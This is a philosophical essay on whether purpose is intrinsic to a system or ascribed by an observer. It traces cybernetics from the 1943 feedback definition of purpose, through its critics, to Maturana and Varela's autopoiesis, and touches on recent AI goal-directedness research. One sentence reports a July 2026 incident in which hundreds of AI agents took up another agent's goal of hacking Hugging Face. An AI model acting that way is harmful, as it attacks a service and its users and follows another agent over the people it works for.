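# Does purpose belong to a system or to an observer's description of it?

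## What is being asked when a system is said to have a purpose

The purpose of a thing is the end it serves or aims at. Since the 1940s, philosophers, biologists and engineers have disagreed about whether machines and organisms have purposes in themselves or whether people only read purposes into them. Researchers who study AI agents now disagree about this too. The usual example is a thermostat, which keeps a room close to 20 degrees by turning a boiler on when the room cools and off when it has warmed up.

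Four people could describe the purpose of a home thermostat differently. Its owner says it keeps the family warm without wasting gas. Its maker says it is meant to meet an energy standard and sell well. A heating engineer says it keeps the temperature at its sensor at 20 degrees. A passer-by who doesn't know about the dial, and sees only the boiler's vapour come and go, thinks it is a timer that rations fuel.

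These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The owner and the maker have different interests in the same device, so they do not contradict each other. The engineer and the passer-by do, because a timer would keep firing the boiler on a mild night and a thermostat would not. All four assume that a strip of metal bending in the warmth has a purpose, which a fifth person might deny.

### Whether, which and whose

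When someone says a system has a purpose, we can ask whether it has one at all, which purpose it has, and whose purpose it is. People who argue about purpose in machines easily shift from one question to another. For example, "Somebody built it to keep the room warm" answers the question of whose purpose it is, but leaves open whether the device has a purpose of its own.

Saying that a system has a purpose tells us nothing about it if everything can be said to have one. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that one can credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, and a broken thermostat that always gives the same output with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. Serious answers therefore add a condition, but they differ on what it should be. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held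 that ascribing beliefs or wants to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. By that standard, even thermostats can have beliefs. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that a true agent can evaluate alternatives, whereas a thermostat only reacts. McCarthy's condition concerns what a description does for the person using it, while the stricter one concerns what happens inside the device, so a thermostat can meet the first and fail the second without anyone being wrong about thermostats.

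Even after we agree that a system has a purpose, it is hard to say which purpose it has. A thermostat's owner says that it keeps the room at 20 degrees, while an engineer says that it keeps its sensor at 20 degrees. Both descriptions fit what the thermostat does on most days. But if someone puts a warm lamp under the sensor, the boiler stays off while the room goes cold, which supports the engineer's description. Other pairs of goals are harder to tell apart. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. To state the problem generally, they treat a goal as a list of propositions that have to come true, and ask how anyone could tell a system directed at that list from a system directed at the same list with one more item on it. Evidence can rule out some of the possible goals and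 still leave many others.

"Whose purpose is it?" can mean more than one thing. When a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, the owner chose the temperature, the maker chose the mechanism, and the device holds the temperature there. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, contrasted a gun, which somebody may use for a purpose, with a target-seeking torpedo, which they counted as purposeful in itself. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) instead treats the goal as something the observer imposes. If the observer is a robot's designer, the goal is part of a specification; if the observer is a biologist studying an organism, the goal may stand in for a hypothesis about how the organism evolved. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes an old reflex of assuming that software cannot have goals, so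 any goal must be the human operator's. In July 2026, however, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and they got that goal from another AI agent, not from a human. The incident is awkward for that assumption, but it does not yet show that the goal belonged to the agents in any deeper sense than 20 degrees belongs to the thermostat.

### What the observer chooses

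In this debate, an observer is whoever draws the boundary of a system, chooses which variables to watch and describes what the system does. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) argued that "system" should mean a list of variables rather than an object, and used a 40-centimetre pendulum to show why. An experimenter pulls the pendulum 30 degrees to one side, lets go, and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30, 10 and −24 degrees, with the minus sign marking the far side. But if the experimenter holds the pendulum still at 10 degrees and then lets go, the next reading is 3 degrees, not −24. The angle alone therefore doesn't predict the next angle. If the list also includes angular velocity, each state can be followed by only one next state.

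The thermostat behaves in the same way. An observer who knows only that a room is at 20 degrees cannot predict whether it is about to get warmer or cooler. If the weather holds, also knowing whether the boiler is on is enough to make that prediction.

Ashby's pendulum gives some support to both sides. Any real object has endlessly many variables, so the observer has to choose which to study. But Ashby says that only certain sets of variables yield this kind of predictability, and that finding them can be a major discovery. The result is not arbitrary, because the observer doesn't decide which sets work.

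Where to draw a system's boundary is also a choice. Glanville (2004), in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics*, observes that the word "thermostat" properly covers the whole heating arrangement, although people often use it for the switch on the wall. The switch controls the boiler if we draw the boundary around the switch, but if we draw it around the whole loop, it is equally true that heat from the boiler turns the switch on and off. Glanville concludes that control lies between the two, not in either one. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which it makes sense to count as part of the person for some activities and as part of the surroundings for others.

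### Feedback, policy and reward

In negative feedback, the gap between the present state and a goal state drives action that shrinks the gap. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room drops to 17, the boiler fires and closes the three-degree gap. The 20 on the dial is the reference value, and the temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity the system keeps steady against disturbances such as an open window. Glanville doubts that a system that nothing could disturb would need a goal or show a purpose.

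Teleology means explaining a thing by the end it serves. The word has a bad reputation in the sciences, partly because it once suggested that a future state causes a present one. A thermostat involves no such backward causation, because it responds to the present gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature. Biologists who wanted to describe organisms as end-directed without implying foresight adopted the term "teleonomy", which Colin Pittendrigh coined in 1958.

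Two further terms come from AI research. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. The thermostat's might be: boiler on below 19.5 degrees, off above 20.5, and no change in between. A reward function or utility function gives each outcome a number and serves as the formal stand-in for a goal. For the engineer's account of the thermostat one could write

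r(T) = −|T − 20|,

where T is the temperature at the sensor. The reward is 0 at 20 degrees and −3 at 17. The owner, who also pays for the gas, would subtract something for every cubic metre burned, and then has a different function and a different goal.

An engineer can work out the policy from the wiring, but nothing in the device computes r(T). A person wrote it down to summarize what the policy achieves. Some machines compute such numbers themselves. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes a ladder of agents with the thermostat near the bottom. The next agents up are a robot vacuum cleaner that keeps track of where it has been, a robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that arrives on time, and a taxi that scores each route for time, cost and comfort and takes the one with the highest expected score. The reward function is part of that last machine's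 mechanism. Large AI models trained by reinforcement learning are harder to classify. Their developers use a reward function to shape the policy during training, but the finished policy may or may not contain anything that corresponds to it.

### From 1943 to the present

The modern argument begins with "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow linked purpose to negative feedback, which made it respectable to speak of purposeful machines. Soon after, Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

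Around 1970 some cyberneticians turned their attention to the observer. In a lecture printed in 1968, the anthropologist Margaret Mead had asked cyberneticians to apply their principles to their own society, and by 1970 the Chilean neurophysiologist Humberto Maturana was insisting that everything said is said by an observer. According to Scott (2004), in *Second-order cybernetics*, Heinz von Foerster of the University of Illinois drew a lasting distinction in 1974 between first-order cybernetics, the study of observed systems, and second-order cybernetics, the study of observing systems.

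First-order cybernetics places the observer outside the system, like an engineer who logs a heating system's temperature without affecting it. Second-order cybernetics includes the observer in what needs explaining. The owner who feels cold, turns the dial up to 21 and then judges the room comfortable is part of the loop, along with the boiler. The question of whose purpose is involved therefore extends to the observer. In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1979) takes from his colleague Gordon Pask the idea that an observer can enter a system by stipulating either the system's purpose or his own.

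Glanville concludes from this that once the observer is inside the system's boundary, nobody can know whether the system has a goal, though it may have one. An outside observer sees the system and the goal as two separate things, notices the system moving towards the goal, and supplies the link between them, so purpose is "a relationship the observer makes and then describes". An observer inside the boundary can no longer separate the two. The argument assumes that nobody inside the loop can tell system and goal apart, which seems too strong, because the owner can test for a goal from inside by opening a window and seeing whether the boiler comes on.

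Von Foerster gives a more general reason to doubt that purpose belongs to the system. When Mr. X calls a painting obscene, we learn a good deal about Mr. X and very little about the painting, and calling a system purposeful may be similar. Maturana's dictum that everything said is said by an observer is not enough to show this, because it applies equally to the statement that a room is at 20 degrees, and few people conclude that temperature exists only in descriptions. Treating purpose like obscenity rather than temperature requires a further argument.

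In 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett began to develop the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. From the 1990s the enactivists, a school in cognitive science that holds that cognition arises through an organism's interactions with its surroundings, again treated purpose as belonging to living things.

Formal work on goals in AI systems gathered pace from about 2018, when Laurent Orseau and two colleagues proposed a way to assess whether a system's behaviour is better explained by treating it as an agent or as a mere device. By 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues had a numerical measure of goal-directedness, and Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera were looking for goal-directedness in the internal activity of neural networks. The motive is largely practical. Rajcic and Søgaard note that people who work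 on AI safety want to catch goals that might otherwise go undetected. The vocabulary has spread well beyond AI safety. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agency as "persistent, goal-directed computation" and describes the goals as often vague or in conflict.

### The answers on offer and the evidence for them

The main candidate answers are these.

- For the early cyberneticians, a system has a purpose when feedback from a goal steers its behaviour, so a working thermostat has one.
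- For Maturana and his student Francisco Varela, neither thermostats nor bacteria have purposes, which exist only in the domain of description, meaning observers' talk about a system as opposed to the processes that make it work.
- Enactivists hold that organisms have intrinsic purpose, a purpose that does not depend on what anyone says of them or uses them for, and that present machines have only what people lend them.
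- On Dennett's view a system has goals if treating it as a rational agent predicts it reliably and well.
- Abel and colleagues think that the question has an answer only relative to a frame, which fixes the boundary, the causal variables, what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal and what counts as adapting.
- Some AI researchers take a goal to be a state inside the system that helps to cause its behaviour and that a good enough instrument could find.

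The feedback, enactivist and internal-state answers are all realist about purpose, meaning that they treat it as a fact that an observer can get right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether Dennett is also a realist about purpose.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these answers, but they do not all address the same question. Conceptual argument can show that an answer would give rocks a purpose, or that it relies on an undefended premise, but it cannot establish what a particular machine is doing. Proofs can establish exactly how far behaviour narrows down which purpose an agent has, but only for agents that fit the proof's definitions. Formal measures have the same limit, and Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that such a measure reveals only how well a formal model fits the system.

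The natural way to choose between rival goals is to experiment on the system from outside. In a sealed room that happens to stay at 20 degrees, a working thermostat and a broken one look alike until somebody opens the window. But behaviour can mislead when something stops a system from acting as it otherwise would. To adapt a case from *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, a person whose body cannot carry out an intended action still has the intention.

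Measuring a system's internals avoids that obstacle but has others. An engineer can open a thermostat and find the part that sets the reference value because she already knows roughly what such a part looks like. Nobody has that knowledge in advance for a neural network, and Rajcic and Søgaard warn that quite different mechanisms may serve the same goal. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. They imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Inspecting the mouse alone would show that it looks for yellow things, but not that its goal is cheese.

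Unlike most experiments, real-world incidents involve systems doing work that has real consequences. *Math for AI safety* remarks that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. This suggests that people find goals useful for explaining failures. It is harder to establish afterwards whether the agent was trying to do anything, because an incident happens once, under conditions that nobody designed to distinguish between explanations.

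## The 1943 feedback definition of purpose and the dispute it started

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to calculate where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. Wiener, Bigelow and Wiener's friend Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, extended the idea to animals and people in a seven-page paper.

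Behaviourism, the school of psychology that admits only observable behaviour as evidence, was then powerful in America. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, behaviourists treated "purpose" and "intention" as dirty words. Rosenblueth and colleagues adopted the behaviourists' method but used it to defend the word "purpose".

### How the classification works

With this method, the three authors examine an object's output, meaning the changes it makes in its surroundings, and how that output depends on input from outside. They leave the object's internal structure to what they call functional study. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and since that covers nearly everything, they subdivide it.

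"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for what it does, and passive if the energy comes from outside. The flight of a thrown stone is passive, and so is the flight of a soaring bird, which steers by using energy that stays in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. Many machines don't meet this definition. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock has a purpose for its maker, but its orderly movement isn't directed toward a final condition. A gun doesn't qualify either, since its owner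 can just as well fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does qualify, because reaching the target is part of how it performs.

Rosenblueth and colleagues divide purposeful behaviour again by whether it uses feedback. Engineers also used "feedback" for amplifiers that return part of their output as input to add to the signal, but Rosenblueth and colleagues mean only negative feedback, and they reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by it. A snake's strike at a frog is not teleological in this sense, because it is too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles. Once the strike has begun, the snake cannot adjust it to the frog's movements.

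The snake example seems to conflict with another claim by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back". Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they use "feedback" loosely here. On this reading, every purposeful act needs a signal from its goal to set it off, but only teleological acts keep receiving signals on the way. This fits the snake, which saw the frog before it struck, but not another of their examples, a machine set to run into a lamp although it cannot detect light. Since that machine never receives a signal from the lamp, it is hard to see how it differs from a gun that somebody has aimed.

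Finally, teleological behaviour may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating where the source will go. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction because the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order prediction because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. The senses also limit prediction. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, because it can judge distance from the intensity of a smell but gets little other spatial information from it.

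### The hand that overshoots

The paper's best evidence concerns how feedback can fail. A machine chasing a moving light may turn too far, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and then overshoot by more in the other direction. Its swings grow until it misses the light altogether.

A simple model reproduces this. Suppose that a machine points 10 degrees away from its target, and that at each step it turns back by k times its present error. Then

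new error = (1 − k) × old error.

If k is 0.5, the errors run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on towards zero. If k is 2.2, they run 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3, because each correction is so strong that the machine overshoots the target and ends up farther from it than before.

Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes people do this. According to Nahas, Rosenblueth answered at once that one does. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, show no obvious disturbance at rest. But when such a patient tries to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. The three authors suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

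Identifying a known fault of machines in a patient is a real achievement for the feedback account. If we moved our arms as the snake strikes, with no correction after the start, damage might spoil our aim but would be unlikely to produce swings that grow. The case supports the claim that feedback guides the arm. It gives weaker support to the claim that purpose consists in feedback, because the patient intends to drink throughout, even though his means of doing so has broken down.

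### "May be interpreted" and "a physiological fact"

The 1943 definition already involves an observer, although histories of cybernetics usually say the observer was introduced around 1970, with the move from first-order to second-order cybernetics. Under the definition, behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as goal-directed, and purposeless if it is not. Even the stricter definition of teleological behaviour refers to the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". Rosenblueth and colleagues also say that each of their divisions picks out one interesting feature arbitrarily, and that other people could classify behaviour differently, for instance by whether output is proportional to input.

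Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow concede that "may be interpreted" looks vague enough to make the distinction useless. They answer that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". When we decide to drink from a glass, we select the purpose and the movements follow. We do not command particular muscles to contract by particular amounts. They think physiology had so far failed to explain voluntary action because an experimenter who stimulates the motor area of the cortex produces movement without triggering any purpose.

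A few lines later, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" applies the same realism to machines, calling some of them "intrinsically purposeful". The argument here is thin, because the evidence about voluntary action comes from our awareness of what we are doing, and nobody has such evidence about a torpedo. The behaviouristic method, which looks only at input and output, also excludes evidence of this kind. At the end of the passage, the paper calls its definition "operationally largely meaningless" and keeps the concept of purpose because it is useful.

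The two strands can fit together, because "may be interpreted" could mean that the behaviour itself supports the interpretation, as a torpedo's does and a roulette wheel's doesn't. Similarly, saying that a bag of flour may be weighed at two kilos describes the flour, even though somebody has to weigh it. On this reading, something must make an interpretation right or wrong, and feedback is the obvious candidate. If the torpedo's course depends on signals from the ship, an observer who thinks the course is fixed is mistaken, and will find that out when the ship turns.

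This seems to be why "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" made feedback the mark of teleology. The paper says that the restriction makes the term precise, and it applies in the same way to animals and machines. The contrast with second-order cybernetics is therefore one of emphasis. The founders of cybernetics knew that somebody was doing the interpreting, but they did not think that the interpreter needed studying.

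### Causes that lie in the future

Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that teleology had been discredited chiefly because it implied a cause that comes after its effect. For example, "The torpedo turned left in order to hit the ship" seems to explain the turn by a hit that comes later and may never happen. They regretted that scientists had rejected purpose along with this idea of causation.

Like the thermostat, the torpedo needs no cause from the future. It turns left because the ship is now to its left. In the model above, each correction depends on the error at that step, not on the zero that the errors approach. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains this with a toilet tank. The open valve lets the water rise, the water lifts the float, and the float closes the valve. These are all ordinary present causes, and together they form a circle.

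The 1943 paper, however, describes purposefulness as "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas considers three readings of the phrase. The first is that the authors meant only to contrast circular causes with one-way causes, though their claim covers all purposeful behaviour, including the kind without feedback. The second is that they considered purpose a convenient description that explains nothing. Nahas prefers the third, that they thought causes belong to the study of a thing's internal workings and purposes to the study of its outward behaviour. On this reading, asking how a goal could cause an act confuses the two kinds of study. The paper's last sentence supports this reading, since it assigns causality to functional relationships and teleology to behaviour.

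The choice of reading affects who is right about the torpedo. If its purpose consists in a feedback loop, the purpose is there whether or not anyone is watching. If purposes appear only when we study a thing from outside and ignore its workings, it is hard to say what "intrinsically" means in the paper.

The argument about future causes removes an old objection to teleology, that it requires backward causation, but it doesn't favour feedback over other accounts of purpose. A man's desire for a drink is also a present cause of his reaching for the glass, so someone who thinks that purpose consists in having desires can reject backward causation just as easily.

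### Taylor's criticism and the car that follows a man

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Richard Taylor (1950) argued that the 1943 definitions were far too broad. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. The goal of purposeful behaviour is a "correlation" with another object or event, but the 1943 paper uses that word once and never defines it. In ordinary English, things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, as almost any two things do.

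The paper's own example of a clock shows the problem. Suppose the clock's spring runs down at ten past four. The clock has then reached a final condition, in a definite relation to the position of the sun. Rosenblueth and colleagues would deny that it was aiming at this condition, because there is no final condition towards which the movement of a clock "strives". But striving is what they set out to define. Taylor suspected more generally that nobody can pick out the goal of an inanimate process without quietly bringing in human purposes. We say that the torpedo's goal is the ship, and not the bottom of the sea, because we know what navies want.

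Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything they had written. Their best-known case, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a driver. They held that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act" (quoted in Nahas), without speculation about the structure of whatever performs the act.

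This is convincing from the point of view of the man on the road. To predict where the car will go next, he needs to know that it is after him, but not who or what is steering. But the example assumes what Taylor doubted, because we are told the purpose at the outset. A driver who only wanted to frighten the man, and planned to brake at the last moment, would act the same way until then but with a different purpose. The difference would show only if the chase finished and the car either braked or didn't. If the man escaped down an alley first, someone watching the road would never know which purpose the driver had.

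The reply also widened the 1943 definition, under which only active behaviour could be purposeful. Rosenblueth and Wiener now included some passive behaviour, giving a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. The change has some logic, since a needle that you push aside does return to north. But it weakens the claim that purpose marks out an interesting class of things. A marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl seems to qualify too, and that case is close to the rock whose goal is to roll downhill. Excluding rocks then depends on the narrower class of teleological behaviour.

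In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had cleared up a good deal, and he accepted the complaint that he had never said what he meant by purpose. Drawing on Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, he answered that an agent behaves purposefully when it desires something and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He used "desire" and "belief" broadly. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor added that we have to infer other people's purposes from what they do, but can know our own without observing ourselves.

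That last remark is Taylor's strongest point. Rosenblueth and colleagues had started from our awareness of voluntary action, and a test that looks only at the act cannot account for that awareness. His own proposal is weakest in its broad sense of "belief". If a belief need never cross the believer's mind, it is unclear why a torpedo that treats engine noise as a sign of a ship doesn't have one. Taylor needs some reason beyond his definition for stopping at people and animals.

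### Older doubts about the thermostat

Taylor also pointed out that the thesis was not new. Ralph Barton Perry had discussed an almost identical one more than thirty years earlier in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

Perry's circle at Harvard had already disagreed about how little a thing must do to have a purpose. Edwin Holt, whose views Nahas describes, imagined a swimming creature with one light-sensitive spot, wired to a fin on the opposite side. Light on the spot makes the fin beat, and the creature turns. With a second spot and fin, wired the other way round, it swims towards the light. Holt considered this behaviour in the full sense because one cannot describe what the creature does without mentioning something outside it, and by that standard a thermostat has a purpose.

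A thermostat's response to cold fits the change in the room, but Perry thought it meant nothing to say that the response occurs in order to fit. He looked for purpose in learning instead. An animal that tries one way out of a cage, fails and tries another has something that keeps it trying and determines what will count as success. Its particular movements are means because it keeps or drops them according to whether they work. An ordinary thermostat, by contrast, keeps firing the boiler even if that stops warming the room.

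This is a more promising way to divide the cases than Taylor's, because an observer can check from outside whether a system changes its methods when they fail. But it still requires interpretation, because someone has to say what the animal was trying to do before its movements can count as different ways of doing it.

### Missing goals and too many goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further problems in "Thoughts on Teleology". The first is that the goal object may not exist. Under the 1943 definition, purposeful behaviour is directed at a correlation with another object or event, and under the feedback version signals from the goal guide it. But a cat may wait at a hole that the mouse has left, so there is no mouse for it to reach a correlation with or receive signals from. People also look for lost keys in houses that don't contain them, and their searching is as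 purposeful as a search that succeeds.

Perry discussed the same difficulty in 1918, using the example of someone looking for a pin. The searcher doesn't want any particular pin, and there may be no pin in the room. Perry answered that the object of the search is hypothetical. A pin would fit the search as a key would fit a lock, whether or not the key exists. In feedback terms, we identify the goal by what would end the correction. The searcher would stop after finding a pin but would keep looking after finding a button.

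I think a defender of the 1943 paper has to accept some version of this.

This is the best answer available, though a thermostat hardly needs it, since its goal is a temperature and not a thing that could go missing. The drawback is that the goal becomes a fact about what the object would do in circumstances that may never arise, rather than a relation between the object and something in its surroundings. An experimenter can still investigate that fact from outside by dropping a pin on the carpet, but not just by watching.

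Scheffler's other objection is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A cat that closes in on a mouse also closes in on the mouse's fleas. The definition lets us interpret the cat's behaviour as directed to either final condition, but we want to say that the cat is after the mouse.

Feedback gives a better answer here than the looser talk of final conditions, because it identifies the goal by which error controls the movement. If the fleas jump off and the cat keeps chasing the mouse, it was never correcting its distance from the fleas. Wherever an experimenter can separate two candidate goals, this method will eliminate at least one of them.

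Such an experiment works less well when the candidate goals are descriptions of the same signal. Suppose a torpedo steers by the sound of a ship's engines, and it goes for a noisemaker that the ship is towing. An engineer may say that the torpedo reached its goal, the loudest noise in the water, while the officer who fired it will say that it missed its goal, the ship. Both can learn from the experiment exactly what the torpedo responds to, and they can agree about every turn it made. They disagree about whether the result was a success, which the officer judges by what the torpedo was meant to do.

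### What feedback settles

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observes that Taylor and Scheffler mainly attacked the 1943 paper's black-box behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological". Both sides more or less took the concept of feedback for granted, and neither disputed the engineering in 1950.

The definition still has a factual core. Whether a device corrects its course when its target moves is a matter of fact, and so are the size of the disturbances it can cope with and the point at which its corrections start to make things worse. An observer can be wrong about these facts, which separate the homing torpedo from the gun and the clock.

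Feedback does not establish whether they amount to a purpose of the torpedo's own, since engineers put the goal there. For organisms, Falk (1981) defends negative feedback as an account of purposiveness against an argument of Taylor's, and looks to evolution to explain how feedback systems arise in nature without an engineer. If that is right, a feedback system can have a goal without a designer. Taylor could still say that a goal without any desire behind it is not what he means by a purpose.

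Later critics accepted the feedback loop but disagreed about where the goal belongs. Powers (1978) objected that Wiener's control diagram made the goal look like an input from outside the system. Maturana and Varela went much further, treating feedback as part of how a system works but holding that the system's purpose belongs only to an observer's description.

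## Maturana and Varela's argument that living systems have no purposes

In the 1960s Humberto Maturana taught biology to medical students in Santiago, and they kept asking him what living things had kept since life began. He could list features such as reproduction, heredity and growth, but he could not tell when the list was complete unless he already knew what a living thing was, which was the students' question. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) gives the answer he and Varela eventually reached. The second chapter of their essay "Autopoiesis", first published in Chile in 1972, argues that living systems have no purposes.

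Maturana and Varela were arguing against biologists who made teleonomy, or apparent purpose, part of the definition of life, as Jacques Monod had recently done. They thought this left the students' question unanswered and made each organism look like a means of carrying out the project of its species. Maturana also thought that purpose and function could not describe an organism as an autonomous whole, because they always relate a thing to something else.

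### The cell and the car

Maturana and Varela define a machine's organization as the relations between its components that make it the kind of machine it is. Its structure is its particular components and all the actual relations between them. Two thermostats can share an organization even if one senses temperature with a metal strip and the other with a chip. If the owner replaces a worn-out strip, the structure changes but the device is still a thermostat. It stops being one if she cuts the wire to the boiler, because that destroys the organization.

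An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produces its own components. Those components keep regenerating the network and mark it off as a distinct thing in space. The standard example is a living cell, whose enzymes and nucleic acids help make more proteins, nucleic acids and lipids. Some of these molecules form the cell's boundary, which keeps the others close enough together to go on reacting. The cell soon ceases to exist if production stops.

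A car also runs by linked processes, but these do not produce its pistons or doors, which come from a factory. Maturana and Varela call such machines allopoietic, because they produce something other than themselves.

Maturana and Varela claim that autopoiesis in physical space is necessary and sufficient for life. A bacterium is therefore a machine, in the sense that no vital force drives it and relations among its parts explain what it does. Unlike a car, it has an identity that does not depend on an observer. Its own operation determines where it ends, whereas an observer has to decide what belongs to a car and what counts as the car's input and output.

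Maturana and Varela deny that purpose is part of the organization of either allopoietic machines, such as cars, or autopoietic ones, such as bacteria. Their distinction can be misread as saying that cars have purposes and bacteria don't. Whitaker (2003), in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a reference work on the theory, even calls purpose the defining feature of an allopoietic system.

### The argument step by step

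Their case runs over about ten pages and comes to this:

1. The organization of a machine consists only of relations between its components and rules for how these interact and change.
2. Given those relations and rules, each state of the machine follows necessarily once the conditions for it occur.
3. A machine's use or aim belongs to a wider context, such as an owner's plans, and an observer supplies that context.
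4. Purpose is therefore no part of the machine's organization, and neither is the function of any of its parts.
5. Since purpose and function are not among the processes that produce the machine's states, they do not explain those states.
6. Living systems are autopoietic machines.
7. Living systems are therefore "purposeless systems".

A thermostat can illustrate their argument. The strip cools and bends, a contact closes, a current opens the gas valve, and the boiler heats the room. At each step one thing acts on the next. Saying that the strip controls the temperature adds no further step. In his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana makes the point with four components. A acts on B, B acts on C, and C slows the production of D. An observer of the whole may say that A controls D, although A need never act on D directly. For Maturana, even "control" and "regulation", the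 basic words of first-order cybernetics, describe relations that an observer draws.

In *Biology of Language*, Maturana (1978) adds the example of a pilot who lands in thick fog on instruments alone. When his friends praise the landing, he is puzzled and says he didn't land anything, he only worked the controls to obtain a certain sequence of readings. Maturana's point is that the same events could take place inside the plane without any flight or landing outside it. He is right about that, but the pilot's reply still contains a purpose, since he was trying to obtain those readings. The example moves the goal from the runway to the instrument panel without removing it, as our engineer moved the thermostat's goal from the room to the sensor.

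Maturana and Varela's own way of explaining life also suggests an objection to the claim that purposes explain nothing. They explain life by organization rather than structure, because different molecules could realize the same organization, and a list of molecules would miss what the cases share. But a thermostat and a caretaker who feeds a stove while watching a thermometer have different organizations, and both keep a room at 20 degrees. Describing them by that goal tells us what they have in common, including what each will do if someone opens a window. If an explanation of life can leave out the molecules, it is hard to see why an explanation that cites a goal can't leave out the organization.

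### Moving the boundary

A thermostat gets its feedback through the room. Maturana and Varela treat such cases very briefly. If a machine M has a feedback loop that runs through its environment, they say, we are really talking about a larger machine M′ that includes the environment and the loop. This lets them say that homeostatic machines, which keep some variable steady, have all their feedback inside them.

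This argument is a problem for the 1943 definition of purpose, although Maturana and Varela don't mention that definition or list the paper in their bibliography. The definition depends on a boundary between an object and its surroundings, since the torpedo's goal is a relation to a ship outside it. If we draw the boundary around the torpedo, the sea and the ship together, the ship becomes a component of a larger machine and is no longer a goal outside it. The noise of the ship's engines is no longer an input, and the turns of the torpedo and the ship are both internal changes. The torpedo has a goal if we draw the boundary around it alone, but the larger machine doesn't have one, even though the physical events are the same in both cases.

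Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, defend a related idea of Maturana's by comparing an arrow, which has a beginning and a direction, with a circle, which has neither. An organism's movements and what it senses alter each other in a loop, which we can start describing at any point. Villalobos and Ward suggest that the organism seems directed at its environment because we observers happen to stand in the environment. Similarly, whether a moving object is approaching or receding depends on the point of reference.

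Maturana and Varela are right that a loop doesn't get a direction just from being a loop, and they leave open that something else may supply one. In a control loop, the direction comes from one quantity staying nearly constant while another changes a great deal. If the weather turns ten degrees colder, a room with a working thermostat might cool by half a degree while the boiler runs for twice as long. The temperature changes much less than the boiler's running time whether we draw the boundary around the thermostat, the house or the street. Similarly, the torpedo's rudder depends on the ship's position wherever we draw the boundary. Redrawing it changes what we call an input, but not what depends on what. The boundary argument therefore works against a definition based on objects and their surroundings, but it is much weaker against the idea that a system's goal is the state at which it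 holds some variable.

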